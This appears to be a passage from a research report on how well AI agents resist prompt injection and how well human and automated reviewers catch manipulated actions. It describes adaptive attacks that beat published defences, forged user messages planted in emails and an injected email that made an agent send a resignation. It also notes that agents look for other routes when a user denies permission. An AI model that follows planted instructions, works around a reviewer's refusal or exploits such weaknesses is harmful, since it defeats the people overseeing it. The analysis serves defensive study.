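### What repetition does to a small success rate

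A 0.5% success rate is much less comforting when the attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*, then *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

With *q* at 0.5%, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is about 39% after 100 attempts, 50% after 140 and 99% after 1,000. Halving *q* only doubles the number of attempts he needs, which is a small obstacle if each attempt takes one email.

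The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened before. Tests that allow repeated attempts show that this is far from true. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. Single attempts succeed 4.7% of the time there, compared with only 0.5% in the competition, because the benchmark uses especially strong attacks. VentureBeat took its figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from the model's system card, the test report a developer publishes with a model. Figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

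| Model | Success in one attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula predicts | Test found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates the attack success rate in every row, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If attacks always worked in 5% of scenarios and never in the rest, the success rate would be 5% after one attempt and still 5% after a hundred. Real systems fall somewhere between this case and full independence between attempts. In the competition, if Opus 4.5 had been equally weak in every scenario and participants had spread their attempts evenly, about seven of the 37 scenarios would have had no successful attacks. In fact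 24 had none, although uneven effort must explain some of the difference.

Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. If he learns from each failure, his fiftieth email will be better than his first, and the formula will underestimate his chance of success. Attempts on many firms that use the same assistant aren't independent either, because the copies share weaknesses.

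David C of the NCSC recommends that organisations log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine his attack and the early failures may expose him. A firm that blocks a sender after two suspicious emails has reduced *k*, which can be as useful as reducing *q*. Blocking senders works less well against someone who can open a new email account for each attempt.

### Results from newer models

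Anthropic's later models did considerably better than the ones in the competition. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, according to the July 2026 system card quoted by Schneier on Security. They succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 20.0%, had hardly improved on GPT-5.5, at 20.8%, and OpenAI's two lesser versions of GPT-5.6 did worse. Anthropic's methods had not yet become standard practice across the industry.

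The best result was for agents that operate a web browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 browser scenarios. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully" in a comment quoted by Simon Willison's Weblog (2026).

VentureBeat found in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published two months earlier, that attackers in this test succeeded in 31.5% of browser attempts with the product's safeguards off and 0.5% with them on. With the safeguards on and the model's extended reasoning off, the rate was already zero across the 129 environments. Much of that version's protection evidently came from the safeguards around the model, so a firm that built its own browser agent on Opus 4.8 might not have had those safeguards.

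Results also vary greatly by task. In a constrained programming task, all 200 attempts to manipulate Opus 4.6 failed, even without safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface with safeguards on, manipulation succeeded within 200 attempts in 57.1% of cases. Neither figure applies to the accounts assistant, which reads emails and calls tools, so its owner would need a test of that specific setup.

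Some of the evidence comes from outside the companies. The security blog Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* says that Claude models from Opus 4.6 onwards are "genuinely a lot harder to attack than previous models", and that most well-known attacks no longer work. Its researcher nevertheless used ChatGPT to produce an image that got Opus 4.7 to save false memories, which would have carried over into later conversations. This single success doesn't show how often such attacks work.

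### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios for the evaluation that Anthropic paid for. It kept them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times against each model and setting. In real life, a successful attack would have leaked sensitive data, committed financial fraud or tricked someone into giving up a password.

| Model | Without an automated reviewer | With one |
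|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% for each |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Manipulation succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 137 of 720 attempts without a reviewer and in 42 with one. The average of 0.09% across three Claude models corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts.

Even with no successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could be above zero. If the true rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *q*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. For 720 attempts, that gives an upper limit of about 0.4%. But the attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario repeat the same attack, so they are far from independent. Counting only the 72 scenarios raises the upper limit to about 4%, so the result, though impressive, can't rule out that one similar attack in 25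 would work.

A bigger limitation is that Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison, so that every model in the test faced them for the first time. Anthropic presents this as a way of making the comparison fair. It also means that the test measured how well attacks on one model carry over to others, and nobody tried to find the particular weaknesses of Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The competition suggests that attacks developed on a resistant model carry over well to less resistant ones, but badly in the other direction. That pattern would produce a high success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol and a low one against newer Claude models, and an attacker who worked directly on Opus 5 might succeed more often.

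Trajectory Labs also connected all the models to the browser through its own software and did not test the safeguards in either company's browser products, so customers who use those products may be safer than the figures imply. Anthropic adds that OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer, which could change the result for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Attacks adapted to a defence

Other defences have had near-zero attack success rates before, but those rates did not last. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and planted instructions. For most of them, the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, got past all 12, most of them more than 90% of the time.

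The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or generic attack software not adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used a program that repeatedly proposed texts, tried them on the defended system, scored how close each one came to succeeding, and used the best to write the next batch. In one version, they also retrained the attacking language model as the scores came in. They separately ran a competition with more than 500 participants.

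The results were bad for every type of defence they tried:

- Two defences emphasise the user's instructions, one by marking which text to trust and the other by repeating the request after the outside material. The success rate rose from as little as 1% with fixed attacks to over 95%.
- Meta SecAlign is a model that Meta trained to ignore planted instructions. Its rate went from 2% to 96%.
- Four detectors screen text for attacks. Three let through more than 90%, and the fourth 71%.
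- MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's real request, and treats any tool call that appears in both runs as a sign of manipulation. The attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about this method, and 95% when he knew how it worked.

Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary business messages, with the harmful step described as a company procedure that the agent had to complete before it could finish the user's task. A detector strict enough to block them would also block a lot of genuine email. People were better than software at writing these texts, at least in 2025. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

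Zhan, Fang and colleagues, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences and bypassed each of them more than half the time.

These percentages don't carry over to a criminal who emails false invoices to an accounts department and usually learns only whether the money arrived. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, for attacks on detectors, the detector's confidence scores. They wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, and did not study how much effort it would take. Most of the 12 defences were also additions to models that are now old, so the study doesn't show that Opus 5 would fail 90% of the time. It does show that a near-zero attack success rate is poor evidence of security when the attacks were designed for something else, since most of these defences had such a result.

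Developers have partly learned this lesson. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained to manipulate the agent in its Atlas browser, rewarding it for successful attacks. The attacking model can test an idea in a simulation, read the agent's reasoning, and revise the idea before using it. Outsiders don't have access to that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find attacks before they do. In one example, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but an email in the inbox made it send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist such attacks and released the new version to users.

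According to Nasr and colleagues, experience with image classifiers suggests that training gives meaningful protection only if the developer keeps searching for new attacks during training, rather than relying on a fixed list. Even then, it protects only against the types of attack that the search covered. In tests by Choi and colleagues, for instance, GPT-5.2 resisted nearly all planted instructions, but about half of the false-data attacks succeeded.

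Attackers may find it harder to adapt to limits that ordinary software enforces outside the model, as in CaMeL, because the wording of an email can't change them. Narisetty and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* and describe the outcome as consistent with the hypothesis but not enough to establish it.

### The argument that complete resistance is impossible

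On 8 December 2025, David C warned that planted instructions may never be fully preventable and advised readers to beware of any product that claims to stop them. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that the problem, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though it expected to keep reducing the risk.

Both statements came before Opus 5, but its results don't contradict them. David C's argument rules out guaranteed protection, but not a very low rate of successful attacks. Bruce Schneier, who writes Schneier on Security, considers prevention impossible in the general case but says developers are getting much better at it in specific cases.

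*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) makes a stronger argument that would apply even to a model that could separate instructions from data perfectly. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The email may contain no command, and the right response depends on whether the approval is real. An agent that ignores all such claims will refuse genuine refunds, while one that believes them can be tricked into paying fraudulent ones.

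Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian build on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, and extend it from sharing information to taking actions. In Nissenbaum's theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what type of information it is, and on what terms it may pass. An attacker can give false information about any of these five factors that would make the action appropriate if it were true.

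Their proof is short, and the accounts assistant can illustrate it. In situation *w*⁺, the timber merchant really has changed banks and sends a notice. In situation *w*⁻, a criminal has taken over the merchant's mailbox and sends the same notice. Let *O* be everything the assistant can observe, including its records and the results of any checks. If *O*(*w*⁺) = *O*(*w*⁻), the assistant must accept the new account with the same probability *p* in both situations. Therefore

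P(accepts in *w*⁻) + P(refuses in *w*⁺) = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1.

If the assistant never pays the criminal, it always refuses the merchant. If it pays only some of the time, at least one of the two errors, paying the criminal or refusing the merchant, has a probability of 50% or more. Better training can't help, because the assistant has no information that distinguishes the two.

The proof is sound, but its conclusion applies only where such pairs of situations exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that the theorem doesn't show they exist in every deployment, and that further verification can remove them. For example, if someone phones the merchant on the number in the firm's records, the two situations no longer look the same. They reply that each check covers only some claims, while an attacker can keep inventing new ones. This is persuasive for an assistant that handles all of a manager's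 email, but less so for one that only pays invoices, because the firm can list the few facts that matter, such as the account, the amount and the delivery, and arrange a check for each.

The theorem also leaves out how much harm the errors do. Refusing every change of bank details until somebody has phoned the supplier is over-cautious in the theorem's terms because it delays genuine notices, but the firm only has to make a few phone calls a month.

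The proof applies to people as well as machines. A clerk who sees only the same notice faces the same calculation, with her own value of *p*. The argument therefore supports getting evidence that the attacker doesn't control, not human approval as such. A person is useful to the extent that she can get that evidence and the software can't.

### How far the experiments support it

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user's instructions did not authorise the assistant to send anything. A second model wrote emails intended to make it reply anyway and revised them after each failure, for up to 15 rounds in each of three parallel runs. The original emails succeeded 0.67% of the time, but after revision the attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The best emails, unchanged, then worked in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3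 Pro.

Attackers usually forged an earlier message from the user and included it in the email, so that the model treated the permission as the user's own. Attacks that used persuasion without inventing such facts rarely worked on Sonnet 4.6.

These results are better evidence about the judgement of current models than about the theorem, because the two situations in the experiment were not truly indistinguishable. The application had information showing that the forged message had arrived inside an email and that the user had never typed it, so software that tracks the source of each piece of data, as CaMeL does, could have withheld the permission. The assistant also had standing instructions to act directly where appropriate and not to ask the user, although Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian list consulting the user as a way to resolve the ambiguity.

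Their other experiments are harder to dismiss. Two of Meta's detectors did about as well as guessing at telling emails with a false claim of authority from nearly identical harmless ones. SecAlign's special training made it do worse than the ordinary model it was based on. When the user had asked only for a summary and the email claimed that the assistant could reply, SecAlign replied 88.2% of the time, compared with 54.0% for the ordinary model. The training had evidently taught it to recognise a certain style of attack, which did not help it work out what its user had authorised.

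Clear instructions helped more. In a test with no attacker, a colleague's email asked the assistant to do something it was allowed to do and also to send an outsider a message it was not allowed to send. GPT-5.4 sent the message in 34% of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had stated that messages to outsiders needed her approval, both rates fell to zero, and GPT-5.2's rate fell from 65% to 12%. A firm can add this instruction without waiting for a better model, but doing so brings back an approval step.

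### What result would settle the question

To convince a sceptic that resistance is near perfect, a developer would have to let people attack the actual product with all its safeguards on and its defences explained to them. The attackers would need months, thousands of attempts, a substantial reward, and the freedom to use false facts as well as planted instructions. An independent body would publish how the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded grew with the number of attempts. If that share levelled off close to zero, the sceptic would have little reason left to doubt that the product resists manipulation. The public competition had enough attackers and attempts, but the vendors' filters were off. The Trajectory Labs evaluation had the reviewers on, but its attacks were tuned on a different model.

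The test would also have to be very large. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that fewer than one attack in 100,000 succeeds takes about 300,000 different attacks that all fail, which is more than the competition collected. Whether a firm needs that much assurance depends on its exposure. If 1,000 firms use the same assistant and each receives one malicious email a week, together they receive 52,000 a year. A success rate of 0.5% would mean about 260 successful attacks a year, and a rate of one in 100,000 would mean about one every two years. Those 260 successes might be tolerable if the assistant can only draft replies, but even one might be too many if it can empty a bank account. The owner of an assistant with that much access should want a cap on payments whatever the test result.

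Evidence against Opus 5's resistance would be easier to produce. If researchers adapted their attacks to the model and its safeguards and succeeded most of the time, as Nasr and colleagues did with the 12 defences, the recent figures would have measured only how unfamiliar the attacks were. That wouldn't prove resistance impossible, since the developer could train against the new attacks and invite another attempt.

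The impossibility argument applies to a job if an attacker can fake any of the facts that make an action right without being detected by any available check. Those facts have to be listed separately for each job. If none can be faked undetected, a good enough model with the right checks could do the job safely. Otherwise, improving the model won't help, and a person who sees only what the model saw will do no better.

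## Do human reviewers catch manipulated actions?

A clerk who approves the accounts assistant's payments protects the firm only when she rejects the bad ones. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how often people reject a dangerous action when an agent asks for permission. The test appeared in the company's announcement of an automated reviewer as the default in Claude Code, so the company had an interest in the result.

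### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment, where the agent asked their permission before it acted. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. The dangerous command did not run even if they approved it.

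The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The published figures also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

This overlap matters for the two-key argument, which assumes that different things deceive the two key-holders. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's. Some commands probably look harmless to both people and programs. Requiring approval from both the testers and the automated reviewer would have blocked 943 commands, compared with 937 for the automated reviewer alone.

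The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start. Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved more than four out of five dangerous commands. Shorter shifts for reviewers would therefore not be enough to solve the problem.

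The rate for developers at work could well be higher or lower than 13.6%. The code did not belong to the testers, and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Someone whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. On the other hand, people often take more care than usual when they know they are being evaluated, and the commands in the test were clearly dangerous, whereas an attacker would try to make a harmful action look routine.

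The comparison with the automated reviewer has its own weaknesses. Anthropic paid for the study and built the reviewer to block destructive commands, so the test suited its product. It also did not publish how often the testers or the reviewer blocked harmless commands, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Indiscriminate blocking is unlikely to explain the result, however, because the reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions in the company's earlier test. The gap of 75 percentage points is also so large that these weaknesses would have to be severe to reverse it. The study is good evidence that people are bad at spotting a dangerous command in a stream of routine ones, but much weaker evidence about a clerk who knows the firm's suppliers and has an invoice in front of her.

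### What the usage figures leave open

Anthropic also reports that, in real use, users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to take an action but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The company takes this as a sign that many users approve actions without reading the requests but look harder at plans.

That may well be true, but an approval rate says very little about the quality of review. Let *d* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* the share of those that the user catches, and *f* the share of safe requests that she rejects anyway, perhaps because she prefers another method. Then

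approval rate = 1 − *d* × *c* − (1 − *d*) × *f*.

When dangerous requests are rare, a user's approval rate can't show whether she catches them. If one request in a thousand is dangerous and she rejects 3% of the safe ones, she approves 96.9% of all requests if she catches every dangerous one and 97.0% if she catches none.

The rejection rate for plans is no better as a measure of detection. A plan sets out how the agent will do a whole task, and users can reject a safe one because they want the task done differently. If the clerk sends back the assistant's proposed payment schedule because she would rather pay the timber merchant on Friday, she has exercised control but hasn't detected any manipulation.

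The company's other comparison measured harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It included only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, on a scale of 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0 for severity, and deleting rows from a live database scored 7. Harm of at least level 7 that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer.

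Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in skill, caution and how risky their work was. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones. Out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, 63 manual and 72 automated sessions would then contain serious harm, reversing the order. When harm occurred in a manual session, a person may have approved the action after careful thought, approved it without reading, or given a standing permission earlier and never seen the request. The comparison gives some reason to think the automated reviewer is no more dangerous in practice than manual approval, but it can't show how well people review what they see.

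### Why people stop checking

Psychologists were studying this problem by 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", about people who supervise automated machinery. According to *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), she argued that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and also takes away the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. A clerk who has matched invoices by hand for ten years knows what the timber merchant usually charges and how its invoices look. Her successor, who has only approved the assistant's matches, has much less knowledge to help her spot a wrong one.

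Automation bias can lead to errors of omission, in which a reviewer overlooks a problem because the system did not point it out, and errors of commission, in which a reviewer follows the system's suggestion despite evidence against it. In one aviation experiment, pilots received false automated alerts to shut down an engine. Every pilot did so, although they insisted in interviews that they would never do this because of such an alert. People's own accounts of how carefully they would review an agent are therefore weak evidence of how carefully they would actually do it.

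Researchers have studied software that advises doctors on diagnosis or treatment. Such advice can improve decisions overall, but wrong advice sometimes makes doctors abandon a correct decision they had already reached. A doctor's agreement with the software is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems, because she might have disagreed if she had not seen its answer. The same applies to a clerk who sees "matches purchase order" at the top of the screen before she looks at the invoice.

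Remedies for automation bias have a mixed record. Adding a second crew member did not reduce it in the cockpit, so having two clerks check the same screen may not help a firm either. Training reduced some types of error but not others. In one experiment, people showed less automation bias when the experimenters held them accountable for the accuracy of their decisions.

Approval fatigue often occurs alongside automation bias, but it builds up with the number of requests, whereas automation bias can affect even the first request of the day. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The study warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. Products that use past approvals to decide which actions no longer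 need approval could therefore grant permanent permission for an action because a tired user kept approving it.

Many approval prompts also give even an attentive reader too little information to judge the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a user may have to approve a script without seeing what it does. Because all the reports describe failures, they can't be used to estimate how often review succeeds, but they show that some prompts didn't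 give even careful users enough information to make an informed decision.

### When a person and a program decide together

Anthropic's testers had no help from the automated reviewer. One might expect a person and an AI system to do at least as well together as the better of them does alone, but on average they don't. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare experiments with different scoring systems, they used a measure called Hedges' *g*. Apart from a correction for small samples, it is

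*g* = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation.

The combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). If scores follow a bell curve, the second figure means that about 59% of results from the better one alone would beat the average combined result.

The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, combining them produced a gain of 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same procedure for several tasks:

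| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI. People who are hardly better than chance at spotting fake reviews can't tell which of the AI's answers to overrule, so they overrule some of the right ones.

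Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. The same team's *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the original analysis, and found the same pattern. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.35. The update deserves less weight than the original because AI agents did the searching, reading and extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. It is still useful evidence that better AI has not solved the problem.

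Anthropic's test seems similar to the hotel reviews, since the automated reviewer was far better than the testers. That is a strong reason not to let a hurried user overrule a block, but a weaker reason not to require approval from both. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and so could change a right answer to a wrong one. If a payment needs approval from both a clerk and an automated reviewer, the clerk can't release a payment the reviewer has blocked. Adding the clerk may delay some genuine payments, but it won't let through more fraudulent ones unless the firm relaxes its other controls as a result.

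Both analyses also suggest dividing the work instead of having a person and an AI make the same decision. In the 2026 update, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this is only an association. Only three of the 106 earlier experiments had assigned separate parts in advance, which is too few to be conclusive. For the accounts assistant, software could compare account numbers, which it does almost perfectly, and the clerk could check whether the timber arrived.

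### Independent studies of people supervising agents

Academic researchers, who have no product to sell, have also tested people working with agents. Their results are mostly discouraging, but more mixed than Anthropic's.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people agents that the researchers had already compromised. Each participant did three realistic tasks, such as choosing among job applicants or answering email. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Of the people who had seen only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed something. The rate was 20.0% with a reminder beside every reply, and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious. Only 2.7% of participants correctly identified the attack.

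The participants rated a medical task as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, yet they noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it, so knowing that the stakes were high evidently did not make them check. Technical professionals did no better than other users. Li and colleagues conclude that expertise can make people more vulnerable, but the rates in the largest group were 6.8% and 9.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison between warnings is also less reliable because the paper's text describes three groups of about 100 people, while its results table gives 183, 60 and 60. More importantly, these people were using the agent to get something done, and nobody had asked them to approve its actions. The study shows how rarely people notice manipulation when they aren't asked to look for it, as when a clerk watches the assistant while doing her own work.

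Dissanayake and colleagues studied people who did have to check the work. They asked 36 programmers to complete short tasks with a coding agent and hand over the result when they were satisfied with it. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

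In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmers did some checking of their own. In 23 cases the check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. In another five, the programmer tested for a plausible problem that was not the real one. In 35 cases the check produced evidence that revealed the defect, but five programmers did not recognise it, and four of the other 30 failed to fix the defect. The remaining two defects came to light in other ways. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning it on ordinary charges revealed nothing, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have shown that the balance was not zero. Clicking on the invoice to confirm that it opens is also a generic check, because a false invoice would open too.

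The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so this doesn't prove that another five minutes would have let them fix the rest. The study also found that an obvious failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct result had come in between. The second group had only six people, so this is only a hint. If it holds up, a clerk who catches a fraudulent invoice may be no more alert than usual a few hours later.

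There is also some evidence that supervision helps. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example with boxes already ticked in the seller's favour. Their 22 participants did some tasks themselves and watched recordings of an agent doing others, which they could pause or reject. When supervising, they avoided 80% of the harmful default settings, compared with 33% when working alone. Avoidance was higher under supervision for 10 of the 16 types of manipulation, equal for four and lower for two. (The paper's text claims an improvement in 14, which its own table doesn't support.)

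Participants often succeeded without recognising the manipulation. They stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. That could work for the accounts department too, because a clerk doesn't have to understand an attack to refuse a payment she can't explain. But Tang and colleagues also found that supervisors concentrated on the agent's chosen path and overlooked the rest of the page. The study had only about ten participants per condition for each type of manipulation, and they were watching a recording of a short task, so the results provide little evidence about supervision over a full working day.

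### Adding a reviewer to a model that can be fooled

A simple calculation shows how much the quality of review could matter. Suppose that 19% of attacks get past a model with no reviewer, roughly the rate that Trajectory Labs found for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the reviewer misses a share *m* of these, the attacks that succeed make up

0.19 × *m*

of all attempts. A reviewer who misses 86.4%, like Anthropic's testers, leaves about 16%. One that misses 11%, like the automated reviewer, leaves about 2%.

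These figures come from different tests, the 19% from planted instructions and the miss rates from obviously dangerous commands. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, so that an attack that has fooled the model is no harder to catch than any other dangerous action. That is probably too optimistic. In the Trajectory Labs evaluation, OpenAI's own reviewer missed about 31% of the attacks that would have got past GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding a person to an automated reviewer also helps less than independence would predict. If their failures were independent, the remaining 2.1% would fall to 1.8%, but with the overlap in Anthropic's study it would fall only to 2.0%.

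The value of *m* for a person also depends on how the firm organises the work. The 86.4% figure does not apply to a clerk who has six payments to check and phones the supplier about each changed account number. The policy researcher Ben Green similarly criticises oversight rules for assuming that people can do what their circumstances often prevent.

### What a reviewer needs

According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a human reviewer does not provide meaningful control if she receives the wrong evidence or sees the case only after the consequence. She needs authority, a checkpoint that comes in time, an independent basis for her judgement, and the power to stop the action. For example, if an assistant proposes to pay a timber merchant's £4,200 invoice that has a new bank account number, she needs to be able to check the number independently and stop the payment before it goes out.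 The experiments suggest she also needs few cases and enough time for each.

If the clerk approves 300 payments a week, this one will look much like the other 299. The firm can instead release payments automatically when the account is on record, the amount matches the order and the yard has recorded the delivery. The clerk then sees only the payments that fail one of these tests, perhaps six a week. This saves effort, and it also makes bad payments less rare among those she checks, so she has more reason to expect one. Programmers can similarly reduce approval requests by confining an agent to a sealed environment. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* quotes Anthropic's figure that this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%.

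The clerk also needs time to do more than reread the invoice. To check a new account number, she may have to phone the merchant and wait for a call back, which she won't do if her manager counts payments per hour. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes removing incentives to approve by default, rotating people between tasks, assigning reviewers who have the right expertise, and monitoring for low-quality approvals. A firm could monitor by occasionally planting a false invoice, much as Anthropic planted a command, and recording whether the clerk stops it. This would give the firm its own value of *m*, which is more useful than a figure from someone else's experiment.

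*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies permission. That is helpful when a programmer wants a safer way to do the same job, but dangerous when the clerk has refused a payment because she suspects fraud. The firm should therefore attach her refusal to the invoice, so that software blocks every payment for it, by any method and in any amount, until someone with authority lifts the block. Otherwise she may have to recognise and reject the same fraud several times.

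Reviewers most need information that has not passed through the deceived system. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much such information helps. They note that a request can look harmless when what makes it forbidden happened several steps earlier. Their proposed system records the agent's tool calls and the source of each file's contents, without relying on the agent's own account. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, using one of four screens.

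| What the reviewer saw | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

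Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. It is unclear whether rearranging the facts also helped, because after statistical adjustment the results are compatible with anything from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Reviewers with the better screens also rejected a few more harmless requests, but not nearly enough to explain the drop in unsafe approvals.

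Even with the short description, these volunteers stopped 45% of the malicious requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The studies differ too much to compare directly. The volunteers had only 12 decisions to make and half of the requests were malicious, whereas a clerk who sees one fraudulent payment a year works in conditions much more like those of the testers. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a confident but mistaken summary could itself cause automation bias, though they did not test mistaken summaries.

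For the timber merchant's invoice, a good screen would show that the new account number came from an email received on Tuesday. Ordinary software can record this without an explanation from the assistant. The clerk would then know what to check, but she would still have to phone the merchant to find out whether the email was genuine.

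## What human control costs, and why users give it up for convenience

A firm's clerk has time to phone suppliers about a few payments a week. Users of programming agents may get dozens or hundreds of approval requests in a day, and many turn them off. The best evidence of how much control they give up comes from Claude Code, which until August 2026 asked for permission before most actions unless the user had told it not to.

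### What users do as they gain experience

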